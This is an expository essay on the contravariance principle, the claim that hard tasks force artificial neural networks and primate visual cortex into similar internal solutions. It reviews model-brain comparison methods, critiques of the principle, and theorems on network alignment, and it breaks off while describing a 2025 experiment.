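# The contravariance principle: whether hard tasks force neural networks and brains into similar solutions

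## Background: networks trained on tasks and how they are compared with the brain

The contravariance principle holds that the harder a task is, the smaller and less varied the set of systems that can solve it. Two systems that both solve a hard task should therefore resemble each other internally, even if one is a brain and the other a computer program. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the computational neuroscientist Daniel Yamins named the principle. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), they wanted to explain why artificial neural networks trained only to recognise objects in photographs predict the activity of neurons in the part of the primate brain that recognises objects, even though the networks' training includes no brain data.

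### From the eye to IT cortex

The same car hardly ever casts the same pattern on the retina twice, because its position, distance, angle, lighting and background vary. To recognise it, the visual system has to give all these patterns one label without giving that label to anything else. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, regard this as the central computational difficulty of recognition. Monkeys and people overcome it in less than a fifth of a second.

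Much of visual object recognition happens in the ventral stream, a chain of areas along the back and side of the brain. Signals travel from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to area V1, then to V2, V4 and finally the inferior temporal cortex, or IT cortex. Each area starts to respond about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, and the first wave of activity reaches much of IT cortex about 100 milliseconds after the image appears. Damage to V1 blinds an animal in part of its visual field. Damage to IT cortex can leave it able to see but poor at telling complex objects apart, though not every study finds this.

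Along the chain, neurons draw on ever larger parts of the scene. A neuron's receptive field is the region of the visual field in which a stimulus can affect its firing. Near the centre of gaze it spans 0.5 to 2 degrees in V1, according to *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information*, against 2 to 10 degrees in V4 and 10 to 30 in IT cortex. (A thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees.)

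The features that neurons respond to also change from area to area. In the mid-twentieth century David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found two main kinds of cell in the V1 of cats, and Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, treats this finding as the start of the modelling tradition. Simple cells fire for a bar of light or dark at one orientation and one place. Complex cells also prefer an orientation but tolerate small shifts in the bar's position. V2 adds sensitivity to texture. Ziemba, Goris and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*, showed monkeys lifelike synthetic textures and noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail, and V2 neurons distinguished the two far better than V1 neurons did. In V4, many neurons respond to the curvature of an outline, and *Representation of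 Natural Contours by a Neural Population in Monkey V4* reports that as a population they pick out its corners and bumps. *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* notes that some V4 neurons prefer a convex or concave part at a particular position relative to the object's centre.

A typical IT neuron is hard to describe as a detector of one thing, because it responds strongly to perhaps a tenth of a varied set of objects, and a human observer often cannot tell what those objects share. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, point out that one neuron may fire for a centipede, a truck and a bridge. They used the firing of individual sites to steer two image generators, one producing textures and the other whole objects. For many sites in the rear part of IT cortex, the two generators produced pictures that were equally effective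 at driving the site and looked quite different overall, but shared some local feature, such as a curved edge. IT cortex also contains some specialised regions. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* describes six "face patches" in each hemisphere of the macaque brain, dense with cells that fire more for faces than for other objects.

IT activity is easier to interpret across a population of neurons. In this field, a representation is the pattern of activity that an area produces for each input. DiCarlo and colleagues review evidence that a weighted sum of the firing rates of a few hundred IT neurons, followed by a threshold, is enough to tell one category of object from others despite changes in position and size. The same readout does much worse on V1. The retinal image must already contain the information about the object, since later areas cannot create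 it. The ventral stream rearranges that information into a form that a very simple downstream circuit could use.

### What a network is and what training does to it

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers, with each layer taking its input from the one before. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called the connection's weight, adds up the products and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

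The most relevant networks here are convolutional. Each unit in the first layer of such a network receives only a small patch of the image. Suppose the patch is 3 by 3 pixels and the unit's nine weights are −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The weighted pixel values sum to 0 over an even grey patch, and to 3 over a patch that is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right. The unit therefore responds to vertical edges, much as a simple cell in V1 might. The network applies the same nine weights, called a filter, at every position in the image, producing a map of where these edges lie. A layer has many filters and produces a map for each. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a map, so a slight shift of the edge makes little difference, as with a complex cell. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps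 and can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers combine features in the same way. The last layer has one unit for each category, and the most active unit determines the network's output category.

This design comes from neuroscience. Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980 already alternated layers modelled on simple and complex cells. Lindsay rightly concludes that a likeness to the brain cannot count as evidence for the model if somebody built it in. Receptive fields that grow in successive layers, for example, come with the architecture. The evidence has to come from matches that nobody engineered, and those depend on the weights.

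Training sets a network's weights. In the standard exercise, the network has to assign each photograph in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images, to one of a thousand categories. The weights start out random, so the network is right about once in a thousand tries. After each batch of images, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and training then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Over many passes through the collection, the network learns to classify the images. AlexNet, an eight-layer network trained this way, beat all earlier programs by a wide margin in 2012 and remains a common model in vision research.

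After training, the filters of the first layer mostly look like small oriented edges. Units in later layers respond to parts of objects, and some respond to fuller features such as faces. No programmer specified these features. Training compares only the last layer's output with the photograph's label, and it changes units in the middle of the network in ways that improve that output.

### Train first, compare afterwards

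Neuroscientists had long tried to model visual cortex more directly, by recording a neuron's responses to many images and adjusting a model until it reproduced them. This worked fairly well for V1. But a model of IT cortex needs several layers, and the number of weights soon exceeds what any feasible recording could determine. In 2012 DiCarlo and colleagues thought it might be practically impossible, with the methods of the day, to find the function that turns an image into a given IT neuron's response.

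In goal-driven modelling, a network's weights come from training on a task rather than from fitting brain data. The modeller picks an architecture and a task that the animal also has to perform, trains the network until it performs the task well, and freezes it. The modeller then gives the frozen network the same images that an animal viewed while electrodes recorded from its cortex, and compares the activity in each layer with the activity in each brain area. A network trained this way is called a task-optimized network. The method has since spread from primate vision to mouse vision and to touch. *Task-Optimized Convolutional Recurrent Networks Align with Tactile Processing in the Rodent Brain* (2025) compares 62 models with recordings from the cortex of rodents.

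In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) found that the upper layers of networks trained to categorize objects in images predict the responses of neurons in IT cortex, and the middle layers predict those in V4. This agreement was not guaranteed, because nothing in the training rewards a unit in a hidden layer for behaving like a neuron. Cao and Yamins remark that several of the most successful models came from computer-vision researchers who wanted to win image-labelling contests and knew very little about neuroscience. The training also differs from a monkey's experience, since monkeys never learn a thousand English nouns. According to the contravariance principle, the task itself explains the agreement.

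### Linear predictivity and the noise ceiling

How good the agreement is depends on how one measures it. The most common measure, linear predictivity, asks how well weighted sums of a model's units predict a neuron's responses to new images. For an image *x*, write *r*(*x*) for the neuron's response and *m*₁(*x*), *m*₂(*x*) and so on for the activity of the units in one layer. The modeller looks for fixed coefficients such that

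*r*(*x*) ≈ *b* + *c*₁*m*₁(*x*) + *c*₂*m*₂(*x*) + … + *c*ₙ*m*ₙ(*x*)

and finds them by regression on some of the images. The right-hand side is what Yamins and colleagues call a synthetic neuron. The score comes from images that played no part in the regression. This step does use neural data, but only to line up units with neurons; the features that enter the sum are whatever the task produced. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, still start from the same scheme, with features from a late layer of AlexNet.

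To see how the score works, suppose a neuron fires 2, 4, 6 and 8 spikes in response to four new images. The mean is 5, and the squared deviations from it add up to 20. If the synthetic neuron predicts 5, 6, 5 and 8, its squared errors add up to 14. That is 6 less than 20, so the synthetic neuron explains 6/20, or 30%, of the neuron's variance.

A score of 30% is better than it sounds, because no model could reach 100%. Neurons do not respond identically when the same image appears twice; their spike counts vary around an average roughly at random. By repeating each image many times, experimenters can estimate how much of the variance depends on the image and how much is noise. The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach with recordings that noisy. If 60% of this neuron's variance is explainable, the corrected score is 30 divided by 60, or 50%. For a noisier neuron with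 a ceiling of 32%, the same raw score would mean that the model had captured almost all of the explainable variance. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) sensibly recommends looking for a better model when the best one falls short of the ceiling, and improving the measurements when it reaches a ceiling that is low.

Linear predictivity ignores many differences between networks and brains by design. If one network has two units with activities *a* and *b*, and another has units with activities *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, any weighted sum of the first pair is also a weighted sum of the second. The two networks therefore get the same score, even though their individual units behave differently. The measure also tests only how well the network predicts the brain, not how well the brain predicts the network. If ten units in a layer of a thousand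 are enough to predict every recorded neuron, the other 990 may compute things that the brain area does not represent, and this need not lower the score.

### Comparing which images look alike

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) skips the fitting. It compares two systems by checking whether pairs of inputs that evoke similar activity in one also do so in the other. The experimenter computes a distance between the activity patterns that two images evoke in a brain area, such as one minus the patterns' correlation across neurons. Repeating this for every pair of images gives a table called a dissimilarity matrix. The experimenter then builds a second matrix from the model's responses to the same images, and the score is the correlation between the two matrices.

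For pictures of a cat, a dog and a truck, the distances in the brain area might be 0.2 for cat and dog, 0.8 for dog and truck, and 0.9 for cat and truck. In a network layer they might be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. The numbers differ but their order is the same, so the agreement would be perfect if only the order were compared, as Nili and colleagues generally recommend. Three pairs are weak evidence, but a set of 92 images, the size they use in their demonstration, yields 4,186 pairs. RSA also has a noise ceiling. They estimate its upper bound from how well each subject's distance matrix agrees with the average over all subjects, and its lower bound from how well it agrees with the average over the other subjects.

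The matrix describes only pairs of images, so researchers don't have to decide which unit corresponds to which neuron. They can compare a monkey's neurons with a human brain scan, or either of them with people's judgements of similarity. But RSA discards information about what each neuron does. With ordinary straight-line distances, any rotation of the activity patterns leaves the matrix unchanged, so features can be spread over the units in many different ways without affecting the score. If researchers compare only the order of the distances, they also discard the sizes.

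The two measures can therefore disagree about how similar two systems are when a model has the right features but gives them the wrong emphasis. Multiplying one unit's activity by ten does not change linear predictivity, because plain regression divides that unit's coefficient by ten. In RSA, however, the unit then dominates the distances, and the score may fall sharply.

Comparisons between networks and the brain usually use neural firing averaged over a window of time, which can hide changes within the response. Shi and colleagues found that about 100 milliseconds after a face appears, many cells in the face patches switch from signaling roughly how face-like the image is to encoding features that tell one face from another. Averaging over the whole response mixes the two codes.

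### Outputs, representations and weights

"Alike" can mean three things when one speaks of two networks, and the contravariance principle makes an interesting claim about only one of them.

Two networks have the same outputs if they give the same answer to every input, but they can still represent those inputs differently. Suppose two networks receive pictures of dots and have to report whether the number of dots is even. One counts the dots and checks the total at the end. The other keeps a single on–off state that flips with each dot. They agree on every picture. But the counting network has different internal activity for two dots and for four, while the flipping network ends in the same state for both. RSA would detect this difference.

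Two networks can have different weights even where their representations match. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 100 units has more than 10¹⁵⁷ such orderings. Doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves the output unchanged. Two networks whose weights look entirely different can therefore be the same for every practical purpose.

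Two systems that solve the same task must agree to some extent in their outputs, while their weights can differ for reasons as trivial as the order of the units. It is less clear how similar their internal representations must be. Cao and Yamins ask how many solutions there are for vision and how similar any two of them are. If a great many dissimilar networks could recognise objects equally well, the task alone would give no reason to expect one of them to match IT cortex, and the match would need some other explanation. If only a few could, and those few resembled one another, we should expect the match. A further question is whether the number of solutions falls as the task gets harder.

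## The case that hard tasks leave few solutions

Cao and Yamins circulated their argument as a preprint in April 2021, and *Cognitive Systems Research* published it in 2024 as *Explanatory models in neuroscience, Part 2*. They were replying to critics who think neural networks are too complicated to explain anything. A trained network can have millions of weights, and nobody has a short formula for what it does, so modelling a brain with one may seem to replace one thing we don't understand with another. Cao and Yamins accept that there may be no such formula, but they think we can still understand why a system is the way it is by working out what it had to achieve and how few designs would have achieved it. Biologists explain fins and wings in much the same way.

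Cao and Yamins picture the possible settings of a network's weights as points on a landscape, where a point's height is how well a network with those weights performs the task. The architecture determines which points exist, and the task determines their heights. If the landscape has a single peak, every system that does well must be near it. If it has many peaks far apart, which one evolution climbed is largely a historical accident. They place object recognition nearer the single-peak extreme, and they think this is because the task is hard.

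### What makes one task harder than another

They define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A can also solve B. If *S*(A) and *S*(B) are the sets of all networks of a given kind that perform each task to a given standard, then A is harder than B when *S*(A) lies inside *S*(B). For instance, a network that can recognise a car anywhere in a picture can also recognise one in the middle, but some networks can recognise one only in the middle, so recognising cars anywhere is the harder task.

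Cao and Yamins illustrate the idea with two visual tasks. In the first, a network has to tell two simple geometric shapes apart on a plain grey background. In the second, it has to sort photographs into the thousand ImageNet categories. The first task can be solved in many ways. If the shapes are a square and a smaller circle, always in the same place, a network could add up the dark pixels, look for a corner, or check a single pixel that only the square covers. None of these methods would work well on the photographs. Far fewer networks can do the second task, and since primates can also recognise objects in natural scenes, Cao and Yamins expect those few to be better candidates for a model of the primate visual system.

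The definition leaves many pairs of tasks unranked. Some networks recognise objects but not speech, and others recognise speech but not objects, so neither task is harder by this definition. Even pairs that look obviously ranked may not be. A network that is right about 80% of photographs in a thousand equally common categories might fail on every photograph from two hundred of them, and would then fail a ten-way task drawn from those two hundred. An ImageNet network also has no output units for "circle" and "square", so it can solve the two-shape task only with a new readout. The definition works best when one task adds a requirement to another, such as a higher pass mark on the same test. An experimenter who wants to plot similarity against difficulty across unrelated tasks needs another scale, and the results may then not bear on the principle as Cao and Yamins state it.

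### From few solutions to similar ones

Part of the principle follows logically from the definition. A harder task puts more constraints on a system, and other things being equal, fewer systems can satisfy a larger set of constraints. The size of the solution set is "contravariant" in the difficulty of the task, meaning that it falls as difficulty rises. This is why Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology.

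Cao and Yamins then argue that if a task is hard enough, success probably requires a particular set of working parts in a particular arrangement, so any two systems that succeed will share them. The systems may still differ in ways that don't affect performance. Cao and Yamins compare this to fins, which evolved separately in several lineages and are alike in the respects that matter for swimming. Yamins and the computational neuroscientist Aran Nayebi (2026) restate the argument in *Contravariance Theory*. They say that a harder task has fewer solutions for a given size of architecture, so any two solutions are more likely to be similar in important respects.

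A harder task may have fewer solutions, but those solutions are not necessarily more alike. Suppose an easy task has eleven solutions, which we can place on a line at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 according to how they represent their inputs. The average distance between two of them is 4 (the 55 pairs have a total distance of 220). If a harder version of the task leaves only the solutions at 4, 5 and 6, the average distance falls to 1⅓, which fits the principle. But if it leaves only the solutions at 0 and 10, the average rises to 10, so the remaining solutions are less alike than those to the easy task.

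The greatest distance between any two solutions cannot grow when a harder task eliminates some of them, because every remaining pair was already in the larger set. But this does little to ensure similarity if the easy task has very dissimilar solutions. If the harder task eliminated solutions at random, we should expect the average distance to stay the same, because every pair would be equally likely to remain. Whether the remaining solutions are more similar therefore depends on which ones the harder task eliminates, and reducing their number is not enough to make them similar.

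Cao and Yamins use "dispersion" for both how large and how variable the set of successful parameter settings can be, which makes it easy to miss that the definition of a harder task constrains the set's size somewhat but hardly constrains its variability. Even size is difficult to compare, because weights can vary continuously and a solution set usually has infinitely many members, so one has to compare something like volumes. Their definition also concerns weights, whereas comparisons with the brain concern representations. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that the earlier paper didn't define difficulty or the size of the solution set with mathematical precision, and they try to do so in their 2026 theorems for networks without redundant units.

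So the argument needs an extra premise, that as a task gets harder, the solutions that stop working are mostly the unusual ones, and those that remain are more similar to each other. For the comparison with the brain, the remaining solutions must also be similar in absolute terms, and the class of systems considered must include both brains and networks. All this could well be true of vision, but it isn't true by definition.

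A more modest version of the premise considers only the solutions that a learning process is likely to find. Yamins and DiCarlo wrote in 2016 that, within one class of convolutional networks, there seem to be few distinct solutions that are "efficiently learnable" (quoted by Elber-Dorozko in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*). On this version, it would not matter if strange solutions existed, provided that neither backpropagation nor evolution ever reached them. But the task would then explain only part of the resemblance between networks and brains, and the learning process would explain the rest. Even the modest version may be wrong, because *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* cites several cases in which networks with feedback connections reached the same training error with different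 internal representations.

Elber-Dorozko offers chess as a counterexample to the claim that hard tasks lead to similar solutions. Chess seems hard enough, yet few people believe that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, plays it the way a person does. A defender of the principle can answer that Deep Blue is a search program, a different class of system, and that solutions should be compared only within a fixed architecture. Cao and Yamins themselves say that a different class of mechanisms will produce a different solution. I think a defender can give this answer, but it limits the principle to systems of the same class.

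A class narrow enough to exclude Deep Blue must still include the brain, which also differs from a convolutional network in many ways.

### The no-miracles argument

Cao and Yamins think that brain recordings already suggest that the surviving solutions cluster in the case of vision. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science, associated with Hilary Putnam, that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. They argue that it would likewise be a wild coincidence if networks trained only to label photographs predicted the activity of neurons in V1, V4 and IT cortex without sharing anything important with the brain.

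Their model case is the structure of DNA, as the philosopher Ronald Giere describes it. The evidence for Watson and Crick's proposal was a pattern of light and dark spots on X-ray photographs. Scientists knew enough about such photographs to say that a molecule like the proposed one would very probably produce this pattern, and that a very different molecule probably would not.

The argument depends mostly on the second judgement. Suppose a network that shares the relevant features of the brain has a 90% chance of reaching a certain score on neural data. If a network without those features has a 0.1% chance, reaching the score makes the odds that a network shares them 900 times higher. If that chance is 30%, the odds only triple. The philosopher Colin Howson objected to the original argument on this point, asking what justifies the assumption that a false theory would rarely succeed. Cao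 and Yamins spell out his objection in the first version of their preprint, but in the revision, eleven days later, they say only that the argument's status is controversial.

Cao and Yamins answer this for vision by pointing out that other models predicted IT neurons less well. These included untrained networks, shallower networks, layers that correspond to the wrong brain area, and "ideal observers", which are given an object's correct category instead of computing it from pixels. If IT neurons were easy to predict, some of these should have done as well as the matching layer of a trained network, and none did. This is good evidence that the trained networks have something the others lack.

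It does not show that a network without the brain's features has only a tiny chance of success. Yamins and Nayebi note that untrained networks with a good architecture often predict neurons well above chance, though usually less well than trained networks. The 2014 networks of Yamins and colleagues predicted a little under half of the variance in IT neurons, about twice as much as models not optimized for performance. That difference needs an explanation, but it is far less extreme than the DNA case.

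Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein built a model of decision-making that deliberately did not represent "action values", or estimates of how rewarding each available action is. Standard analyses still found action values in the model's activity. A correlation shows only that two quantities are related to some degree, and any variable that helps with a task is probably related to the task's inputs and outputs. This is a serious problem for studies that report only a significant correlation. It is less of one for Cao and Yamins, who compare how well rival models predict the same neurons. But Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues are right, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, that predictive success alone does not establish an explanation. They point out that if a model detects edges by subtracting one blurred copy of the image from another, it is a further claim that cells in the brain do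 the same.

Cao and Yamins proposed the contravariance principle to explain the match, so the match cannot also be an independent test of it. If the resemblance is not a coincidence, it could come from the difficulty of the task, the architecture or the training images. To separate these causes, researchers have to vary the difficulty and see whether the solutions become more similar as the task gets harder.

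### Four evolutionary histories

Cao and Yamins distinguish four ways the ability to perform a task could have evolved. In the "unique" scenario, only one line of descent could have produced an animal that performs the task. In the "convergent" scenario, distant lineages evolve the ability separately, and all arrive at a similar design. In the "contingent" scenario, several quite different designs would have worked, but evolution happened to produce only one. In the "multiple" scenario, several different designs actually evolved. Cao and Yamins expect a model that performs the task to look like the brain only in the unique and convergent scenarios.

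Studying living animals may not show whether the unique or the contingent scenario is true, because a biologist would find a single design in nature under both. Evolution ran once, and nobody can rerun it from a different starting point. Training a network comes closer to a rerun because the modeller can change a constraint and observe what happens, which Cao and Yamins regard as one of the method's main attractions. If networks from many starting points keep arriving at the design found in the brain, the contingent scenario becomes less likely. The inference is weaker to the extent that engineers copied the architecture from the brain.

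Cao and Yamins acknowledge that the contingent scenario could hold for many parts of the brain. A structure may have barely changed over long periods because development cannot easily produce anything else, although biologists usually regard such stability as a sign of strong selection. A lineage with limited genetic resources might also settle on one design for an easy task when many other designs would have worked equally well. Evolution, unlike an engineer, has to economise on energy and build with the materials at hand. In such cases, we would learn little about the animal from a network trained on the task. Their diagram of the principle places humans, macaques and mice on one landscape, which they say is unlikely to be accurate because each species faced its own pressures. They call the approach a heuristic and do not claim that any task has a unique solution.

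These concessions are sensible, but they make the principle hard to refute. When networks and primates make different errors, Cao and Yamins say this is expected, because the networks' training tasks are not quite the ones primates evolved to perform. One could then attribute a close match to a highly constraining task and a poor match to a difference between the tasks. To avoid this, researchers need a way to judge how hard and how similar two tasks are before looking at the brain data.

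Elber-Dorozko makes the related point that the brain may perform a task well without having been optimized specifically for it. A scientist who has never seen a lightbulb might notice that it gives off heat and model it as a radiator. The radiator would heat just as well, but it would explain little about the bulb, whose design makes sense only as a way of producing light. She considers chess a similar case for people, because no brain evolved to play it.

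Her example of swimming contrasts with Cao and Yamins's fins. The best model of movement through water would probably resemble a fish, but people swim differently because their bodies also have to walk. By Cao and Yamins's definition, swimming and walking together are harder than swimming alone, so the person belongs to a smaller set of solutions than the fish-like model. The same may be true of vision. A monkey uses its eyes to reach, climb and follow moving things as well as to recognise objects, while a network trained only to classify photographs just has to recognise objects. Even if very few solutions could meet all the monkey's demands, the network could still differ from the monkey in every way that classification alone permits.

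### Natural tasks or simple stimuli

Even if the principle is a tautology, it can be useful if people habitually act against it, as Cao and Yamins think experimental neuroscientists do. Neuroscientists usually reduce a task to its simplest version, understand that thoroughly, and work up to more realistic ones. But a reduced task may have many dissimilar solutions, so fitting the data becomes too easy to tell good models from bad ones. Cao and Yamins advise researchers to use the challenging, natural task from the beginning, both to train networks and to choose the images for comparing networks with brains. A network may score lower on the harder task and still be the better model. Cao and Yamins cite 2016 work by Hong, Yamins and colleagues as an example of how training on images with little variation can produce features unlike those of neurons. They also suggest using small networks to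 narrow the range of solutions.

The advice to train networks on harder tasks, like the rest of the argument, depends on the premise that the solutions to harder tasks are more alike as well as fewer. If they were fewer but just as varied, training on harder tasks would bring a network no closer to the brain on average.

Many vision scientists had already argued about using natural images as stimuli. *In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) defended simple stimuli such as bars, spots and gratings (patterns of parallel stripes), mainly by citing their record in V1 research. The standard model of the 1980s treated a simple cell as a single filter and a complex cell as a combination of two. Researchers later found that it left out several effects. For example, a V1 neuron's sensitivity changes with the overall contrast of the image, and stimuli outside its receptive field can suppress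 its response. According to Rust and Movshon, all of these effects were found in experiments with artificial stimuli rather than natural images.

Rust and Movshon object to natural images mainly because too many things in them vary together. In a photograph, a vertical edge at one point usually continues above and below it. If a neuron fires, an experimenter cannot easily tell whether it responded to the middle of the edge or to its continuation. With drawn bars, the experimenter can show one without the other. They would use natural images to test a finished model. If it failed, they would go back to artificial stimuli to find out what was missing.

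Rust and Movshon were just as doubtful about deriving a model of the visual system from a goal. In a well-known example, Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for filters that could reproduce natural images with as little activity as possible, and found filters resembling those of V1 cells. Others started from different goals, and Rust and Movshon objected that nobody knows which goal the brain satisfies and that the model's details depend on the choice. Cao and Yamins see Olshausen and Field's work as a forerunner of their own. Later work found that networks trained on object recognition, a harder goal, predict V1 neurons substantially better than Olshausen and Field's approach does. This supports choosing a harder goal, though it does not establish that recognition is the right one.

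The two sides disagree less about IT cortex than about V1. Rust and Movshon concede that natural stimuli may be the best or even the only way to begin in higher areas, where neurons have complex properties and nobody knows the circuitry. In the same issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, argued for using natural stimuli to study the early visual pathway, where Rust and Movshon thought the case for them was weakest.

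The argument was still going on eleven years later, at a symposium of the Vision Sciences Society. In the abstracts for *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology* (2016), Movshon again defends synthetic stimuli, while Johannes Burge says that many models account very well for responses to artificial stimuli but generalise poorly to natural ones. Burge also reports that, in the depth and motion tasks he studied, the best rules for processing natural stimuli predict how people perform with the classic artificial ones. If natural tasks are harder in Cao and Yamins's sense, one would hope to see this asymmetry, with solutions to the natural task carrying over to the artificial one but not the other way round.

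*In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* provides evidence on the other side. It describes a model that did well on a large database of natural images but got basic facts wrong about masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see. Simple artificial stimuli exposed the fault. The corrected model reproduced the basic trends in masking and was still competitive on the database. Performance on the natural images therefore did not distinguish the faulty model from the corrected one. Cao and Yamins attribute this same failing to reduced tasks.

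The task used to train a model is distinct from the stimuli used to test it. Elber-Dorozko considers an experiment in which people choose repeatedly between two options and learn from the results. She thinks it can yield useful, if simplified, insights because people presumably bring a general decision-making ability to it. A model trained only on that experiment need not acquire that ability. Likewise, a network trained only to tell zebras from tigers might call anything black and white a zebra. Testing it with a chessboard, though a highly artificial stimulus, would reveal the mistake.

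## What has been proved about minimal networks

Cao and Yamins argued that a hard task leaves few solutions, but did not show that those solutions are alike. In *Contravariance Theory*, released in July 2026, Yamins and Nayebi try to fill this gap mathematically. They prove that, under certain conditions, two networks that agree in a loose sense must also agree in a much stricter one, down to their individual units.

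Four months earlier, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) had proved a weaker result about agents that act under uncertainty. Older theorems had shown that an agent can act optimally by using a model of its environment, but not that it needs one. Nayebi proved that an agent does need such a model if its average regret is low, where regret is the gap between what the agent achieves and the best it could have achieved. If the agent sees the whole state of its environment, one can approximately reconstruct from the agent how each action changes that state. If it sees only part of the state, it must also keep a memory that works like a set of beliefs about the rest. The theorem identifies information that a capable agent must have, but not how the agent spreads that information over its units, so recordings from two equally capable agents could still look very different.

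### Weak and strong alignment

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. Each unit adds its own constant to the sum, which sets how much input it needs before it responds. Yamins and Nayebi compare networks by these sums, before the negative ones become zero.

Two layers are weakly aligned if an affine map (weighted sums plus constants) turns the activity of one into the activity of the other for every input and keeps different activity patterns distinct. They are strongly aligned if their units can be paired one to one so that each unit's summed input is a fixed multiple of its partner's.

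If two units in network A have sums *a* and *b*, and two units in network B have sums *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, the two pairs are weakly but not strongly aligned. Linear predictivity cannot distinguish weak from strong alignment, but Yamins and Nayebi's first theorem shows that the ambiguity disappears if the next layers also match.

### Why a linear map cannot erase a kink

A ReLU's output stays at zero while its input sum is negative and rises once the sum is positive, so its graph has a kink at zero. The next layer only adds up weighted outputs, so its sums keep this kink. When *a* is held at 1 and *b* rises from −2 to 2, the next layer's sums in network A change slope at *b* = 0, where the second unit switches on. In network B, they change slope at *b* = −1, where *a* + *b* becomes positive, and at *b* = 1, where *a* − *b* becomes negative. An affine map can stretch, tilt or combine these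 curves, but it cannot move a kink or create one where all the curves are straight. So no affine map turns A's next layer into B's.

The proof reverses this reasoning. If the two networks are weakly aligned at both layers, their kinks must fall in the same places. In the plane of possible values of *a* and *b*, each unit's kinks form the straight line where its sum is zero. Each unit in B must therefore have the same zero line as some unit in A, and two linear functions with the same zero line are multiples of each other.

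The theorem applies only to units that produce a kink. Yamins and Nayebi call a ReLU "used" if its sum is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight. Its kinks must also be distinguishable from those of every other unit. A unit whose sum is negative for every input contributes nothing. One whose sum is always positive may carry useful information, but it passes its sum on unchanged, and the theorem does not distinguish it from a combination of other units that do the same.

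### A measure of difficulty

The number of used units a task requires also measures how hard the task is. For a given layer in a given kind of architecture, *m* is the smallest number of used units with which any network reaches a given loss (the error that training reduces). If some network reaches that loss with 50 used units in the layer and none does with 49, *m* is 50.

The measure is consistent with Cao and Yamins's definition of a harder task. If every network that solves task A also solves task B on the same inputs, the smallest count among A's solutions is at least as large as the smallest among B's. Lowering the permitted loss also never reduces *m*. Unlike their definition, *m* can also be used to compare object recognition with speech recognition, if the same architecture can handle both. Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate *m* for any real task, because that would require searching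 every possible network. They suggest estimating it by narrowing a layer and retraining the network, or by removing units and measuring how fast performance falls.

By the first theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every used unit in the earlier layer of one has its own partner in the other. A network that reaches the required loss has at least *m* used units in that layer, so if the layer has *d* units, at least *m*/*d* of them have a partner. In a layer of 512 units, this guarantees that at least 75% match one to one if *m* is 384, but only about 10% if *m* is 50. The true share could be much higher, because a trained network may use far more units than it needs.

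The guarantee also weakens as the network grows. If an engineer doubles the layer to 1,024 units and the task still needs only 384, the guaranteed share falls to 37.5%. This fits Cao and Yamins's advice to use small networks.

For ReLUs, this theorem allows a unit's sum to be a negative multiple of its partner's. The two units then have the same threshold, but one is active exactly when the other is silent, so an experimenter who recorded their outputs would be unlikely to call them the same unit. The later theorem, about networks without redundant units, rules out such pairs.

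The theorem assumes that the two networks match linearly at two layers and infers that their units match. The task's difficulty guarantees only that there are many used units to match, and does not cause the match. The theorem would also hold for an easy task, but it would guarantee fewer matching units. It therefore does not yet show that solutions become more alike as tasks get harder.

### When the linear match is only approximate

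No two separately trained networks match perfectly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. Write *e*₁ and *e*₂ for the root-mean-square errors of the affine maps at the two layers, and *w* for the most that B's weights between those layers can magnify an error. The share of units that match to a chosen accuracy is then at least

*m*/*d* − (*w* × *e*₁ + *e*₂)² / (*κ*² × *d*)

The constant *κ* depends on the required accuracy and on the family of networks being compared. As the errors shrink to zero, the second term also shrinks to zero, and the guarantee returns to *m*/*d*.

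How useful the formula is for real errors depends on *κ*. With *m* = 384 and *d* = 512 again, and *w* = 2, *e*₁ = 1 and *e*₂ = 2, the bracket squared is 16. If *κ* is 0.5, the second term is 0.125, and the guaranteed share falls from 75% to 62.5%. If *κ* is 0.1, the second term exceeds 3 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi prove that *κ* is greater than zero by showing that a value of zero would contradict the exact theorem. The proof does not give a value for *κ*, and they leave calculating it for standard architectures to future work.

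### From the last layer back to the earlier ones

Yamins and Nayebi's second main result addresses why two networks should match linearly in the first place, which the first theorem does not explain. An experiment by Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), reported in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, suggested the result. They trained several copies of a network similar to AlexNet, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the training images. The units used softplus, a version of the ReLU with a smooth bend instead of a kink. The researchers showed every copy the same 10,000 photographs, fitted linear maps between copies on 80% of the photographs and tested the maps on the rest.

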